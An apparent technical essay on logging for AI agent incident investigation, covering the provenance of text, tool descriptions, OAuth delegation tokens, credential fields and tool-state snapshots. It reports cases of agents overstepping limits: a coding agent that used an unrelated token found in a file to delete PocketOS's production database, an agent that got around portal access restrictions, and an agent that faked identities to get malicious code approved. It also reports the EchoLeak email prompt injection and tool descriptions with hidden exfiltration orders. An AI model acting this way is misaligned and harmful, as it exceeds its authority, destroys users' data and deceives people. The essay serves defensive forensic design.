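| Transfer records, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans produced false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked suspicious. The fixed rules missed only cases where a summary lost a constraint through paraphrasing but kept every identifier. Removing the fields that link each text to its origins reduced the share of faulty steps identified from 98.3% to 48.3%, the largest drop of any removal. Those links seem to be the best thing for a developer to record first.

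The scores are less informative because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of faults their fields describe. The competing logs lacked those fields, so a wide gap in scores was likely. The test also cannot show how often such faults occur in practice, and Shah and Kathrotia call for broader evaluation on live systems. The paired hashes ought to expose a tool reply that was cut before delivery, but none of the six kinds of fault tested this.

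The fixed checks took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. Records averaged 524 bytes. Model-based checks take longer because each adds a call to a model.

### Tool instructions change too

A tool's description also reaches the model through the harness, and it often comes from the company that runs the tool. It can change without the agent's developer doing anything, so it belongs with the returned data.

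The shop's payment company might switch the refund tool from dollars to cents and update the description on the same day. If the harness still has the old description, the model will enter 120 for a $120 refund and the customer will receive $1.20. An investigator who reads the current documentation will see "cents" and blame the model for using the wrong unit, although the description in the model's input gave the unit as dollars.

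A tool's description can also be malicious. Ezell and colleagues point to tools that appear innocuous but have hidden instructions in their descriptions, such as an order to send a user's data to an attacker. If the attacker later restored the harmless wording, no evidence would remain on the tool's own site.

The developer should keep each tool's complete definition as the model received it, including the description and accepted arguments, and record who supplied it and when the harness fetched it. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for the versions of all available tools. A version number alone may not be enough, because a supplier can reword a description without changing the number. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness hash each definition whenever it loads one, which would catch any rewording. Since definitions are usually short, the developer could store each distinct text once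 and log only the hash with each run. An unexpected new hash would also prompt someone to read the new text before the agent relies on it.

Worked examples in the prompt need the same treatment. Instructions the model learned in training do not appear in its input, so an investigator depends on the model's version and the developer's training records for those.

A record that a model received an instruction does not prove that anything enforced it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of developers' instruction files for coding agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. The log should therefore distinguish a refund limit that is only written in the prompt from one that the harness checks.

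### EchoLeak: a public record without the email

Outsiders may learn little about what a model received, as in the case of EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and, according to The Decoder, warned Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May.

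The public catalogue entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), dates from June 11. The entry describes the flaw in one sentence, as command injection in Copilot that lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. It lists no affected version. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The scores differ because the two organizations disagreed about whether the attack could alter data and whether its effects extended beyond the vulnerable component. The entry does not explain either organization's judgements. The description is so general that Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a 2026 advisory for a different flaw, uses almost the same words.

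Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the problem and that customers were unaffected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. That may well be true, but the public advisories do not include the records an outsider would need to check it.

Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that Copilot's harness had failed to filter the malicious input and block the harmful output, but not how the model had handled the email. The model may not have distinguished the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they want the email, prompts, outputs and reasoning, as well as documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences against prompt injection and for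 the later patch.

The record of the email should include both the message as stored in the mailbox and the text the harness delivered to the model. If the hidden commands were in the mailbox but not in the delivered text, the filter removed them and the investigator has to look for another cause. The change logs matter because the first fix failed, and an investigator who tested the May version would be studying different defences from those in place in January.

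Microsoft's customers have their own audit logs, but these consist largely of references. According to Microsoft's documentation, the fields for each file or email that Copilot accessed include an identifier, a name, a link, and a flag for whether Copilot detected an injected instruction. The flag would be "false" for both a harmless email and an attack that escaped detection. Prompts and responses are also recorded as message identifiers with flags, according to the documentation.

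The text may be available elsewhere. Microsoft states that the audit log for agents built in Copilot Studio omits the conversation, but that a separate product attempts to retrieve it. A more general Microsoft page states that the unified audit log captures prompts and responses. Even with the conversation, a customer would still need the email, and a link is useless once someone has deleted the message.

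### Content, a hash or a link

Web pages raise the same difficulty, because their owners can change them at any time. If the manufacturer moved the damp-room warning to the top of the lamp's manual a week after the agent's mistake, the shop would have to rely on its own records to show where the warning had been.

| What the shop kept | What it can prove after the change | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
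| Full content | What the harness recorded as the reply, with the warning at character 30,000 | That the manufacturer's server sent exactly this text |
| Hash | That today's manual differs from the reply, or that a copy found elsewhere matches it | What the reply contained, if no copy survives |
| Link | Which address the agent requested | What the page contained at the time |

A link alone is the most misleading of these. An investigator who followed it would find the warning in the first paragraph and conclude that the model had ignored that warning. With a hash, the investigator would at least know that the current page differed from the one the agent received, and could look for an older copy in a web archive or ask the manufacturer for one. A matching hash would establish that the older copy was identical to the page the agent received.

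A mismatch can also have a trivial cause. Many pages include a date or an advertisement that changes with each visit, which is enough to change the hash. Hashing the main text separately from the rest of the page reduces the problem.

Recording the full content is the only option that lets an investigator read the reply without outside help, but the manufacturer could object that the shop had edited its copy. A hash that the shop recorded at the time would answer this objection if the shop could not change the hash too. Shah and Kathrotia's design puts each record's hash into the next record, so a later edit breaks the chain. An operator who controls the whole store could still rebuild the chain, a case that Shah and Kathrotia exclude from their design. Storing the hash with an outside party would make such a rebuild detectable. To prove what the server sent, the shop would still need the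 manufacturer's own log or an independent copy.

If a source keeps its old versions, a developer can record a link with a version number instead of a copy. Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number for external data and ask for the full data when the source has no versioning. They also ask for a full copy of any memory that the agent can write to. Emails and ordinary web pages rarely have dependable versions, so a developer who expects to investigate them should store their content.

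Like OpenTelemetry, Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing the full text separately, with only hashes and pointers in the log. For sensitive identifiers, they use a keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute. With an ordinary hash, someone could find an order number by hashing every possible one until the result matched.

Developers have less choice about storing screenshots, because an agent can't capture a screen again once it has changed. If the developer kept only the hash, the image can't be recovered. A pointer to text is similarly useless once someone deletes the text. If an agent has copied part of a web page into its memory, Shah and Kathrotia want the original session kept for as long as that memory exists.

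## How the agent got access

A service that accepts a request may log little more than the word "authenticated", meaning that it checked the credential and found it valid. Recall the customer who asked the shop's agent about a stranger's order and got an answer. The order service's log of that request might have one line:

```
16:20:41  req_88  get_order  order=51907  authenticated
```

To find out what went wrong, the shop needs answers to four questions that this line leaves open:

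- Which identity did the order service see?
- On whose behalf was the agent acting?
- What did the credential permit?
- Where did the agent get the credential?

Knowing that the agent used the shop's support account is not enough to establish who it was acting for, what it could read or how it got the key. The same account could be in use when a customer asks a question and when an employee tests the agent. The account may be able to read every order, or only those of the customer in the chat. The harness may have attached the key, or the agent may have found it in a note where an employee once pasted it. The fix depends on these details. If the account can read every order, the shop should narrow its permissions. If the key came from a note, the shop also has to cancel it and find out who else could read the note.

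A fuller entry would look like this:

```
16:20:41  req_88  get_order  order=51907  accepted
          identity      support-agent
          on_behalf_of  customer_207
          permitted     orders.read, all customers
          source        developer's key, attached by harness
```

The shop probably has to combine two logs to make this entry. The order service can supply the identity and the permissions, and the harness has the customer's name and where the key came from.

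The record has to show the permissions in force at 16:20:41. If the shop narrows the support account's permissions the next morning, someone who checks the account a week later will see permissions that would not have allowed it to read order 51907. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine calls for evidence of the agent's effective permissions, its list of allowed tools, the scope of its token and any limits by time or task, as they stood when it acted. A written policy that agents get only the access they need does not prove that this agent had only that access on the day.

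It also helps to record which of its permissions the agent used. Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use when running. If the support agent has read only one customer's orders at a time for a year, the shop can limit its access to one customer's orders at a time without breaking anything.

### Where a credential can come from

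Ezell and colleagues list four sources of access: none needed, the user, the developer, or an account the agent created. Each needs slightly more detail.

The lamp's manual is public, so the agent needs no credential to read it. The log should say "none needed" rather than leave the field empty, because an empty field could also mean that nobody recorded the source. That entry should not be used for an agent that got past a barrier. Infosecurity Magazine mentions an OpenAI agent that met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and read non-public files. If the log recorded only that the agent had no credential, those files would look public.

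A user can give the agent access by signing in to the shop's website, which creates a session that ends when the user signs out. A user can also type a password into the chat, which then appears in the transcript and works until the user changes it. If the developer supplied the credential, the log should show whether the harness attached it outside the model's input or placed it in that input, where a malicious page might induce the agent to reveal it.

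If the agent creates an account, for example on a carrier's website to track a parcel, the developer should keep the account name, the details the agent gave, and any terms it accepted. Otherwise the account may outlive the task with nobody responsible for it. The other service's records may also be misleading. Infosecurity Magazine describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which an agent created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. Someone with only the project's records might take those identities for separate people, and the agent's own log would be the easiest way to connect them.

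Ezell and colleagues offer their four sources as examples, and three situations fit them poorly:

- An agent may find a credential that nobody gave it, such as a key in an old file. The key may belong to the user, but "credentials from the user" suggests that the user handed it over.
- Several agents, or agents and people, may share one credential. Its source may be perfectly clear while the identity in the service's log fits any of them.
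- An agent may exchange one token for another. The new token comes from the server that issued it, but its authority comes from the earlier token.

Two fields would cover the four named sources as well as found and exchanged credentials. One records who owns the credential, such as the user, the developer, the agent or a third party. The other records how it reached the agent, whether it was supplied for the task, attached by the harness, found, created or exchanged. The key in the old file would then have "user" in the first field and "found" in the second.

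Shared credentials need a different remedy, because a description of the source can't distinguish between the people and agents that use them. Infosecurity Magazine recommends that each agent have a unique identity, a named owner, a record of who approved it and a list of its credentials. If the shop has to keep a shared key for a while, its harness can log each use of the key with a call identifier that the order service also records. This log will miss any request an employee makes with the same key from a laptop, because that request doesn't pass through the harness.

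### A token in an unrelated file

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that no human approved the deletion.

The best evidence on how the agent got access comes from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. In a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine and used it to send a command, volumeDelete, that erased a storage volume. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the token was long-lived and had access to the whole account. Railway received the request, so it was well placed to establish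 which token the agent used. But it couldn't see the user's machine, so its account of how the agent found the token presumably relies on the customer.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, claims that the file had nothing to do with the agent's task. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Crane said that the agent ran into a credential mismatch during routine work, looked for a token, and found one that his company had created to add and remove custom domains (web addresses). The two companies had reasons to blame each other, but their accounts agree on the main points. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports Crane's complaint that nothing warned him of the token's "blanket authority" when his company created it. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice of scope obvious, and that the easiest way to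 create a token gave it more access than the work required.

The four questions have these answers:

| Question | Answer in the PocketOS case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A holder of PocketOS's Railway token | Railway |
| On whose behalf | A PocketOS developer who had set a routine task | Crane |
| Permitted | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces | Railway |
| Source | Found in a file; created to manage domains | Crane; Railway confirms only that the agent found it on the machine |

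Railway's API could not distinguish the agent from an ordinary program. Abdelwahab writes that it carried out the request just as it would one from a typed command or an automated build-and-release job. Such a service can log a valid token and a deletion, but not that an agent got the token from a file.

A narrower token would have limited the damage. Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and a project token can cover just one environment, such as the staging copy developers use for tests. Abdelwahab distinguishes these tokens by how much of the customer's infrastructure they reach, not by which operations they allow, so a project token might still have permitted a deletion inside that project. Railway's fourth option, OAuth, lets a user grant an outside application specific permissions. A token's permissions can be much wider than its purpose, so the log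 should record the two in separate fields, in this case "created to manage domains" and "permits everything in the account".

After the agent deleted the data, Crane asked it why. Financial Express quotes the agent's reply that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Because the agent wrote this after the outcome, it is poor evidence of what led to the call. Railway has since recovered the data.

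### A token that names both the user and the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use a person's account at another service without the person's password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, a string the program sends with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade a token it already holds for a new one. The new token can name both the user and the program acting for that user.

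In the shop, the exchange would work as follows:

1. The customer signs in, and the shop obtains a token that represents the customer. In an exchange this is the subject token.
2. The harness already has a token that represents the agent, the actor token.
3. The harness sends both to the authorization server. It names the order service as the target and asks for permission to read orders.
4. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. If everything is in order, it issues a new token.
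5. The harness attaches the new token to its request to the order service.

Decoded, the new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud":   "https://orders.shop.example",
  "sub":   "customer_207",
  "act":   { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "jti":   "tok_5521",
  "exp":   1790000000
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the token's issuer, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token. The subject, "sub", is the customer, and "act" identifies the agent as the actor. The "scope" field lists the permissions, "jti" identifies this token, and "exp" gives its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

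The order service can now check whether order 51907 belongs to customer_207 and refuse the request if it doesn't. It can also give the agent fewer rights than the customer has, for example by letting the agent read an address but not change it. If the service copies "sub", "act", "scope" and "jti" into its log, a reader can answer three of the four questions from one line.

The token does not show how the harness obtained the customer's token. An agent that found a customer's token in a file could submit it for exchange and receive a new token that looked normal. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorization server does not check who is asking, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. The server should therefore authenticate the program that requests an exchange and log its name. The customer's token can also include a "may_act" field that identifies who may act for the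 customer, so the server can refuse anyone else.

### What the shop loses when the agent uses the customer's login

If the harness skips the exchange and uses the customer's own login, or sends the authorization server only the customer's token, the order service can identify only the customer. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and write that the acting party is then "indistinguishable" from the user within the rights the token gives. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify both the agent and the customer it represents.

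The order service's log would differ by one field:

```
DELEGATION
16:31:05  get_order  order=48213  sub=customer_207  act=support-agent

IMPERSONATION
16:31:05  get_order  order=48213  sub=customer_207
```

The missing field matters most in a dispute. If customer_207 denies asking for a refund, the impersonation log shows only that someone with the customer's access requested it. If a faulty agent requested the wrong refund for 500 customers, the log would also look as if 500 customers had each made an odd request. To stop the agent, the shop might have to end the customers' own sessions, because the service has no separate identity for the agent that it could block.

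The harness's log can fill part of this gap when the shop runs the agent itself. If a customer gives a password to another company's shopping agent, the shop cannot use the log because it has no access to that company's harness.

Impersonation can still be reasonable if the older software behind a service cannot read the actor field. The authorization server can limit an impersonation token to certain permissions, a short period or a single use. Its record of the token exchange may be the only evidence that an agent was involved, so the shop should keep that record for as long as it keeps the order service's log.

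Even if the harness sends both tokens, it may not get a delegation token back, because Jones and colleagues let the authorization server's policy and configuration determine whether the new token names both parties. A developer can check by running one test request and looking for the agent's name in the order service's log.

### When one token leads to another

Suppose the support agent passes a question to a separate delivery agent, which exchanges the token again before it calls the carrier. The authorization server can record the chain by placing one actor inside another:

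```
"sub": "customer_207",
"act": { "sub": "delivery-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "support-agent" } }
```

The outermost actor is the current one, so the delivery agent is making this call on the customer's behalf and received the task from the support agent. The specification requires the carrier to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow the request. Their names are included only for information and are useful mainly to an investigator.

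A token exchange also does not link the tokens' lifetimes. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event, after which renewing the old token need not affect the new one. Cancelling the old token does not necessarily cancel the new one either. The new token lasts a minute in one of their examples and an hour in another. If the shop discovers at 17:00 that someone stole a customer's token and cancels it, an hour-long token obtained in exchange for it at 16:50 could still work until 17:50.

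An investigator would need to find every token that came from the stolen one. The authorization server can make this possible by logging the identifiers on both sides of each exchange:

```
16:50:02  exchange  subject_token=tok_5490  actor_token=tok_0031
                    issued=tok_5533  scope=orders.read  expires=17:50:02
17:00:10  cancel    tok_5490
17:00:11  cancel    tok_5533  reason=derived_from_tok_5490
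```

Pustozerova and colleagues list tracing an incident's cause through delegation and authentication tokens as an open research problem. It is difficult partly because companies represent delegation differently. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications supply the building blocks but no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token, or to mark what kind of entity the actor is. McGuinness proposes keeping three names separate: the registered application ("client_id"), the person who authorized the action ("sub") and the actor ("act.sub"). If the shop's chat application ran a support agent and a sales agent under one registration, only the actor's name would distinguish them. An additional field would classify the actor, so that a service wouldn't have to guess from a name like "support-agent" whether it is dealing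 with software.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or checking the chain of actors from one exchange to the next. They define six profiles, which include disclosing the whole chain, part of it, or only the actor. Interests conflict over this choice, since the carrier may want the full chain for its own investigations, while the shop may prefer not to reveal which internal agents it runs.

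Both proposals are still Internet-Drafts. Unless new versions replace them, McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November 2026 and Prasad and colleagues' draft on 17 December. A later reader may need to interpret a token under different rules, so a developer who copies actor names into a log should also keep the token's fields in their original form, without the signature that makes the token usable.

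Cloud services can also improve their records by changing how agents connect. Railway now offers a Model Context Protocol server. According to Abdelwahab, a user signs in through the browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent's software may reach. The tokens are short-lived and are not stored on disk. With this kind of arrangement, the service can log who gave consent, when, and for which projects, whereas a token from a file comes with no such consent.

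### How to record a credential without storing the secret

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. A log that contains working tokens is therefore a collection of keys. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among the things to document, but an investigator rarely needs the secret itself. These fields can take its place:

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
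|---|---|---|
| Token identifier | tok_5521 | Finds the same token in the issuer's log |
| Keyed fingerprint | fp_9c41 | Shows that two entries involve the same secret |
| Issuer | login.shop.example | Shows whom to ask, and who can cancel the token |
| Scope | orders.read | Shows what the token permitted |
| Expiry | 16:25:39 | Shows whether the token still worked at a given time |
| Owner and route | customer_207; exchanged from tok_5490 | Shows where the agent got it |

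The harness may not be able to read all of this from the token. Jones and colleagues treat an access token as opaque to the program that uses it, even if its format is readable. The authorization server's reply supplies some of the fields. It should include the token's lifetime, but it has to include the scope only if that differs from what the program requested. A harness that logs only the reply could therefore leave the scope blank when it received everything it requested, so it should log the requested scope too.

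Plain API keys and passwords often have no identifier, so the fingerprint has to identify them. As with order numbers, the harness should use a keyed hash, since someone could guess a weak password from an ordinary hash. The developer should store the hash key away from the log. If the developer changes the hash key, the same credential will produce a different fingerprint, so each entry should also record which version of the hash key the harness used.

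Clean credential fields are not enough, because the secret can appear elsewhere in the log. Abdelwahab prints the command that deleted PocketOS's data with the token blanked out, since the original command contained it. The file that the agent had read also contained it, as would any model input that included the file's text. An invented log of a similar case shows how a harness could replace the secret with its fingerprint wherever it appears:

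```
09:14:22  call_9   read_file  path=scripts/domains.env
          returned: API_TOKEN=[secret fp_9c41]
09:14:31  call_10  shell  "curl ... Bearer [secret fp_9c41] ... volumeDelete"
          credential  owner=user  route=found_in_call_9
                      scope=account  expiry=unknown
```

The matching fingerprints show that the token in the deletion command came from the file. If the script that manages domains logs the same kind of fingerprint, an investigator can also confirm what the token was originally for.

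The harness must make the replacement before it writes the entry, since later removal may miss backups and copies in other systems. This is easy for credentials that the harness attaches, because it already has the exact text to look for. Credentials that the agent finds are harder, because the harness has to recognise an unfamiliar string as a secret, and filters that look for typical formats will miss some. When a secret does get into a log, the developer should revoke it and record the revocation, because removing the text does not help if someone has already read it.

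Tokens can also contain personal information. Jones and colleagues advise issuers to include only what is necessary, which might mean using a pseudonym in place of the user's name. An investigator can still trace a pseudonym such as customer_207 to a person as long as the shop keeps the list that links them, and the shop can restrict access to that list more tightly than access to the log.

### Valid access is not authorization

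The PocketOS deletion passed every check Railway's API applied. The token was valid and its scope included the command. But nobody had asked for a deletion. According to Abdelwahab, the agent was acting on an interpretation of its task and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

The same problem can arise without a found credential. Suppose customer_207 asks only when the lamp will arrive, and the support agent refunds the $120. The payment service receives the identities of the agent and the customer it represents. The token permits refunds, and the harness obtained it by a proper exchange. All four answers are acceptable, but the refund is still unauthorized because the customer did not request it and no employee approved it. An investigator can discover this only by comparing the call with the customer's message and any later approval.

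Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a separate policy layer decide whether to allow each sensitive action, so that the decision does not depend on the model's reasoning. The record would contain the relevant inputs, along with the verdict, policy version and approval that *Agent Flight Recorder* provides for. This is clearly better than recording "authenticated", but it shows only that a rule allowed the action. A rule that permits refunds up to $200 would have allowed this one. The magazine also notes that several permitted steps can combine into an outcome nobody intended, as with the $600 refund split into three.

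A user's request does not settle the question either, since the user may lack the authority to make it. An employee might tell the agent to export every customer's address, and the agent might do so under the employee's identity. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that an agent can faithfully execute dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user, and that whether this counts as a security incident depends on the threats the system's designers had in mind. They want developers to document the trust boundaries between user and system. The shop would therefore write down in advance which requests an employee may make through the agent, so that an investigator can check the export against that list.

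A change of credential is one warning sign that a harness can detect as it happens. In Crane's account, the agent met a credential mismatch and then searched for another token. If a harness keeps a list of the credentials assigned to each task, it can check every outgoing call against that list and hold any call that contains another secret until a person approves it. The log should then link the refused attempt, the new credential and the approval. The check works only if the harness recognises the secret, and it would not have stopped the $120 refund, which used the credential the shop had assigned.

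## Tool state before, during and after an action

Tool state is the data a tool holds at a given moment that affects what it does next, such as the contents of a shopping cart, the rows of a database or the page open in a browser. Because the effect of a call depends on this state, an agent can hold the right credential, follow the user's request and still produce an unwanted result.

Tool state is different from the agent's memory of the tool, which can be out of date. An agent may have a note that it emptied a shopping cart on Monday, but if the user added an item on Tuesday, the shop will charge for that item. Tool state is also different from a list of calls, because a call that adds one item to a cart does not show how many items the cart then held.

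### One ink cartridge and a charge of $55

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy one ink cartridge for under $40. The cart already holds an $18 pack of paper from yesterday. The agent adds a cartridge at $34, the price rises to $37 two minutes later, and then the agent checks out. The shop charges $55 before tax and delivery.

```
CALLS
09:01  call_K  search_products  query="ink cartridge"
09:02  call_L  add_to_cart      item=ink-204  quantity=1
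09:06  call_M  checkout         payment=saved_card

CART SNAPSHOTS
09:00  before   paper $18              total $18
09:02  during   paper $18   ink $34    total $52
09:06  after    paper $18   ink $37    charged $55
```

An investigator with only the calls and the charge would see one cartridge, one checkout and a $55 bill, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the limit and bought a $55 cartridge. Each snapshot corrects a different part of that conclusion.

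| Added to the calls and the charge | What the investigator can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The paper was in the cart when the agent started, so the ink probably cost $37 | The price when the agent chose the ink |
| During | The cart held both items, for $52, before the agent checked out | The source of the other $3 |
| After | The user paid $37 for ink and $18 for paper | Whether the paper was there already, and whether either price had changed |

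With all three, the investigator knows that the cartridge stayed under the limit throughout, that its price rose after the agent had chosen it, and that the paper accounts for most of the unexpected cost. It is still unclear whether the agent made a mistake. If the reply to call_L listed the whole cart and the harness delivered that reply to the model, the agent went ahead even though the model had been shown the paper. If the reply contained only "item added", the model had no sign of the paper, and the developer should change the tool or have the agent read the cart before it pays.

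Ezell and colleagues mark tool state as useful for identifying contextual factors in an incident, but not system factors or cognitive errors. The cart example suggests that tool state can also help identify cognitive errors. Together with the delivered text, the snapshot from 09:02 helps an investigator judge whether the agent overlooked something, which their scheme classes as a cognitive error.

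The timing of the middle snapshot matters too. A copy made at 09:05 would already show the ink at $37. Its total would match the charge, so nobody would learn that the price had changed. Where practical, a developer should copy the cart after every call that changes it and again just before payment, since payment is the hardest step to undo.

### Why the calls do not determine the result

The general relation is

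S1 = f(S0, a, e)

S0 is the earlier state, a is the agent's actions, e is every other change, and S1 is the later state. The function f represents the tool's rules for how the actions and other changes turn S0 into S1. The order of events also matters, because a price rise after checkout would not have cost the user anything.

In the example, S0 is a cart with $18 of paper. The actions are adding the ink and checking out, and e is a $3 price rise between them. Under this shop's rules, adding an item leaves the others in place, and checkout buys everything at the current price. The charge is therefore 18 + (34 + 3) = 55. Changing one element at a time gives different bills for the same calls:

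| Change to the example | Element | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $55 |
| The cart starts empty | S0 | $37 |
| The price stays at $34 | e | $52 |
| The shop fixes a price once the item is in the cart | f | $52 |
| Adding an item replaces whatever was there | f | $37 |

An investigator can therefore work out the final state from a call log only if they also know S0, f and e. Developers rarely know f in full for a service that another company runs, and that company can change f overnight. Recording S1 directly avoids the calculation, and the service's interface version is worth recording with it.

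An investigator working backwards who knows everything except e can find its net effect, here $3, but not which changes produced it, since a $5 rise with a $2 coupon would have had the same effect. The formula also shows why a retry after an unknown outcome is safer with a call that sets the quantity to one than with a call that adds one.

### State that does not appear on the page

Part of S0 may not be visible on the screen. In Ezell and colleagues' browser example, consent to a data-collection policy was given in an earlier session. The site would typically store that consent in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser keeps and sends back with later requests, and stop showing its consent banner. The snapshots from today's run then show a page without a banner, and an investigator cannot tell from them whether somebody accepted the policy, somebody refused it, or the site has no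 consent banner.

The difference can matter if the user later complains that the site passed the agent's searches to advertisers. The log of today's run contains no record of consent because nobody gave any today. The developer would need the cookie to show that someone had made a choice, and the log of the earlier session to show whether it was the user or the agent.

Personalization works similarly, because a tool's result can depend on whose information it uses. Suppose members of the shop pay $34 for the cartridge and everyone else pays $37. If an agent's login expired between adding the ink and paying, the three snapshots would be the same as those from the price rise, and an investigator would blame the shop's pricing for a problem with the login.

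For a browser, the developer can record these things at the start of a run:

- whether the browser profile was new or had been used before
- which account was signed in, if any
- the language setting and the location that the site could infer from the network address
- the name of each cookie, with a keyed fingerprint in place of its value, because some cookies work like passwords.

Some of these can change during the run, so the record needs an update when the agent signs in or a session expires.

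If every run starts in a new browser profile, the developer knows the browser's part of S0. The consent banner will also appear, so the log will include the agent's answer to it. But once the agent signs in, the shop can use years of purchase records stored on its own servers, and it may have put the account in a group that sees higher prices as a test. The developer cannot copy the shop's part of S0 and should record it as unknown.

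Reading the state can also change it. For example, opening a product page may add the item to a "recently viewed" list or extend the login session. If a harness takes extra snapshots through the agent's own account, it may alter what the agent sees next. Taking them through a separate read-only interface would avoid this.

### Snapshots, differences and event histories

A developer can record state as full copies, as lists of what changed between copies, or as an event history, which is the tool's own list of every change in order. Unlike the agent's call log, an event history also includes changes made by other people and programs. For the cart it might read:

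```
Tue 18:40  paper-11  added            by=user
Wed 09:02  ink-204   added  price=34  by=agent
Wed 09:04  ink-204   price 34 -> 37   by=shop
Wed 09:06  checkout  total=55         by=agent
```

The first line shows that the user, not an earlier run of the agent, added the paper. None of the snapshots could show who added it.

| Record | What drives the cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshots | The size of the state and the number of copies | Changes that somebody made and reversed between copies; who made each change |
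| State differences | The number of changes, plus the work of finding them | The same things, and everything that stayed constant unless a starting snapshot exists |
| Event history | All activity in the tool, including other people's | Changes that bypass the service's logging, such as a direct edit to the database |

Full copies, differences and event histories can require very different amounts of storage. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls to a database of a million rows and changes three rows. Full copies at the start and after each call would total 41 million rows. A record of the differences would contain only the old and new values of the three changed rows. An event history would contain the same three changes and perhaps thousands more made by customers and employees in the same hour. For a cart with two items, full copies take up little extra space and are easier to read.

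A state difference also depends on which two moments the program compares. Between 09:00 and 09:06 the difference is "ink-204 added at $37", which omits the price of $34. The difference also omits changes that were reversed between the two snapshots. If an agent exported a private file to a public folder and deleted it a minute later, the folder would look identical in snapshots taken before the export and after the deletion, although somebody could have downloaded the file in between.

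A developer can make the copy smaller by including only the records that the task concerns, but this may miss side effects, such as a refund that automatically cancels a delivery. A better option is to copy every record that the agent's credential allows it to change directly, though this copy will be large if the credential has broad permissions.

Large copies can also be inconsistent. Copying a million rows takes time, and if an employee moves an item between warehouses during the copy, the snapshot may list the item in both places or in neither. Many databases can produce a copy that reflects a single moment, and the developer should use that feature where it exists.

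A sensible way to record a valuable database is to take a full snapshot at the start of the run, keep the event history during it, and take another snapshot at the end. Applying the events to the first snapshot should produce the second. If it doesn't, either an event is missing or somebody changed the data in a way that the history doesn't record.

None of these records removes the gap between reading and acting. A model may take several seconds to choose its next call, and a person asked for approval may take an hour. The agent then acts on a state that may no longer exist, as it did when it paid for ink it had last seen at $34. A harness can close the gap if the service accepts conditional requests. It sends the version number of the cart it read, and the service refuses if the cart has since changed:

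```
09:06:10  checkout  expected_version=7  actual_version=8  refused
09:06:11  get_cart  version=8  ink $37  total $55
```

The agent can then ask the user or go ahead with the new total, and the log shows that the agent had received it. For a service without this feature, the harness can record when the agent last read the cart and when it paid. These times won't prevent an unexpected total, but they show how old the agent's cart information was when it paid.

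### What shopping protocols return about a cart

An agent that shops through a merchant's programming interface can get a much better record than one that clicks through the website. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes ACP, an open standard that Stripe built with OpenAI and Meta. ACP's *Checkout* reference, whose examples use the version dated 30 January 2026, states that each call returns the merchant's latest authoritative state. A reply contains the items and quantities, the totals, the session's status and any messages, such as a warning that a price has changed. It can also include the times of the last update and of expiry, the buyer's loyalty tier, and discounts that the merchant applied automatically. The loyalty tier and automatic discounts would show some of the personalization that a web page hides.

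A harness that stores these replies in full gets a snapshot after every call without extra work. For an existing session, it can get the earlier state by making a retrieve call before the first change. Stripe lists a newer version of the specification, dated 17 April 2026, so the log should also include the reply's version field.

Under ACP, a list of items in an update replaces the whole previous list. In the cart example, an agent that sent only the ink would therefore remove the paper and pay $37. Someone who read this request as "add ink" would be applying the wrong f.

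The call that completes the purchase takes the payment details and optional information about the buyer, but has no field for the agent's expected total. If the ink's price rose after the last reply, the harness might first receive the $55 figure in the completed order, although the payment token could have its own spending limit. Retrieving the session immediately before payment reduces this risk, but the price could still change between the two calls.

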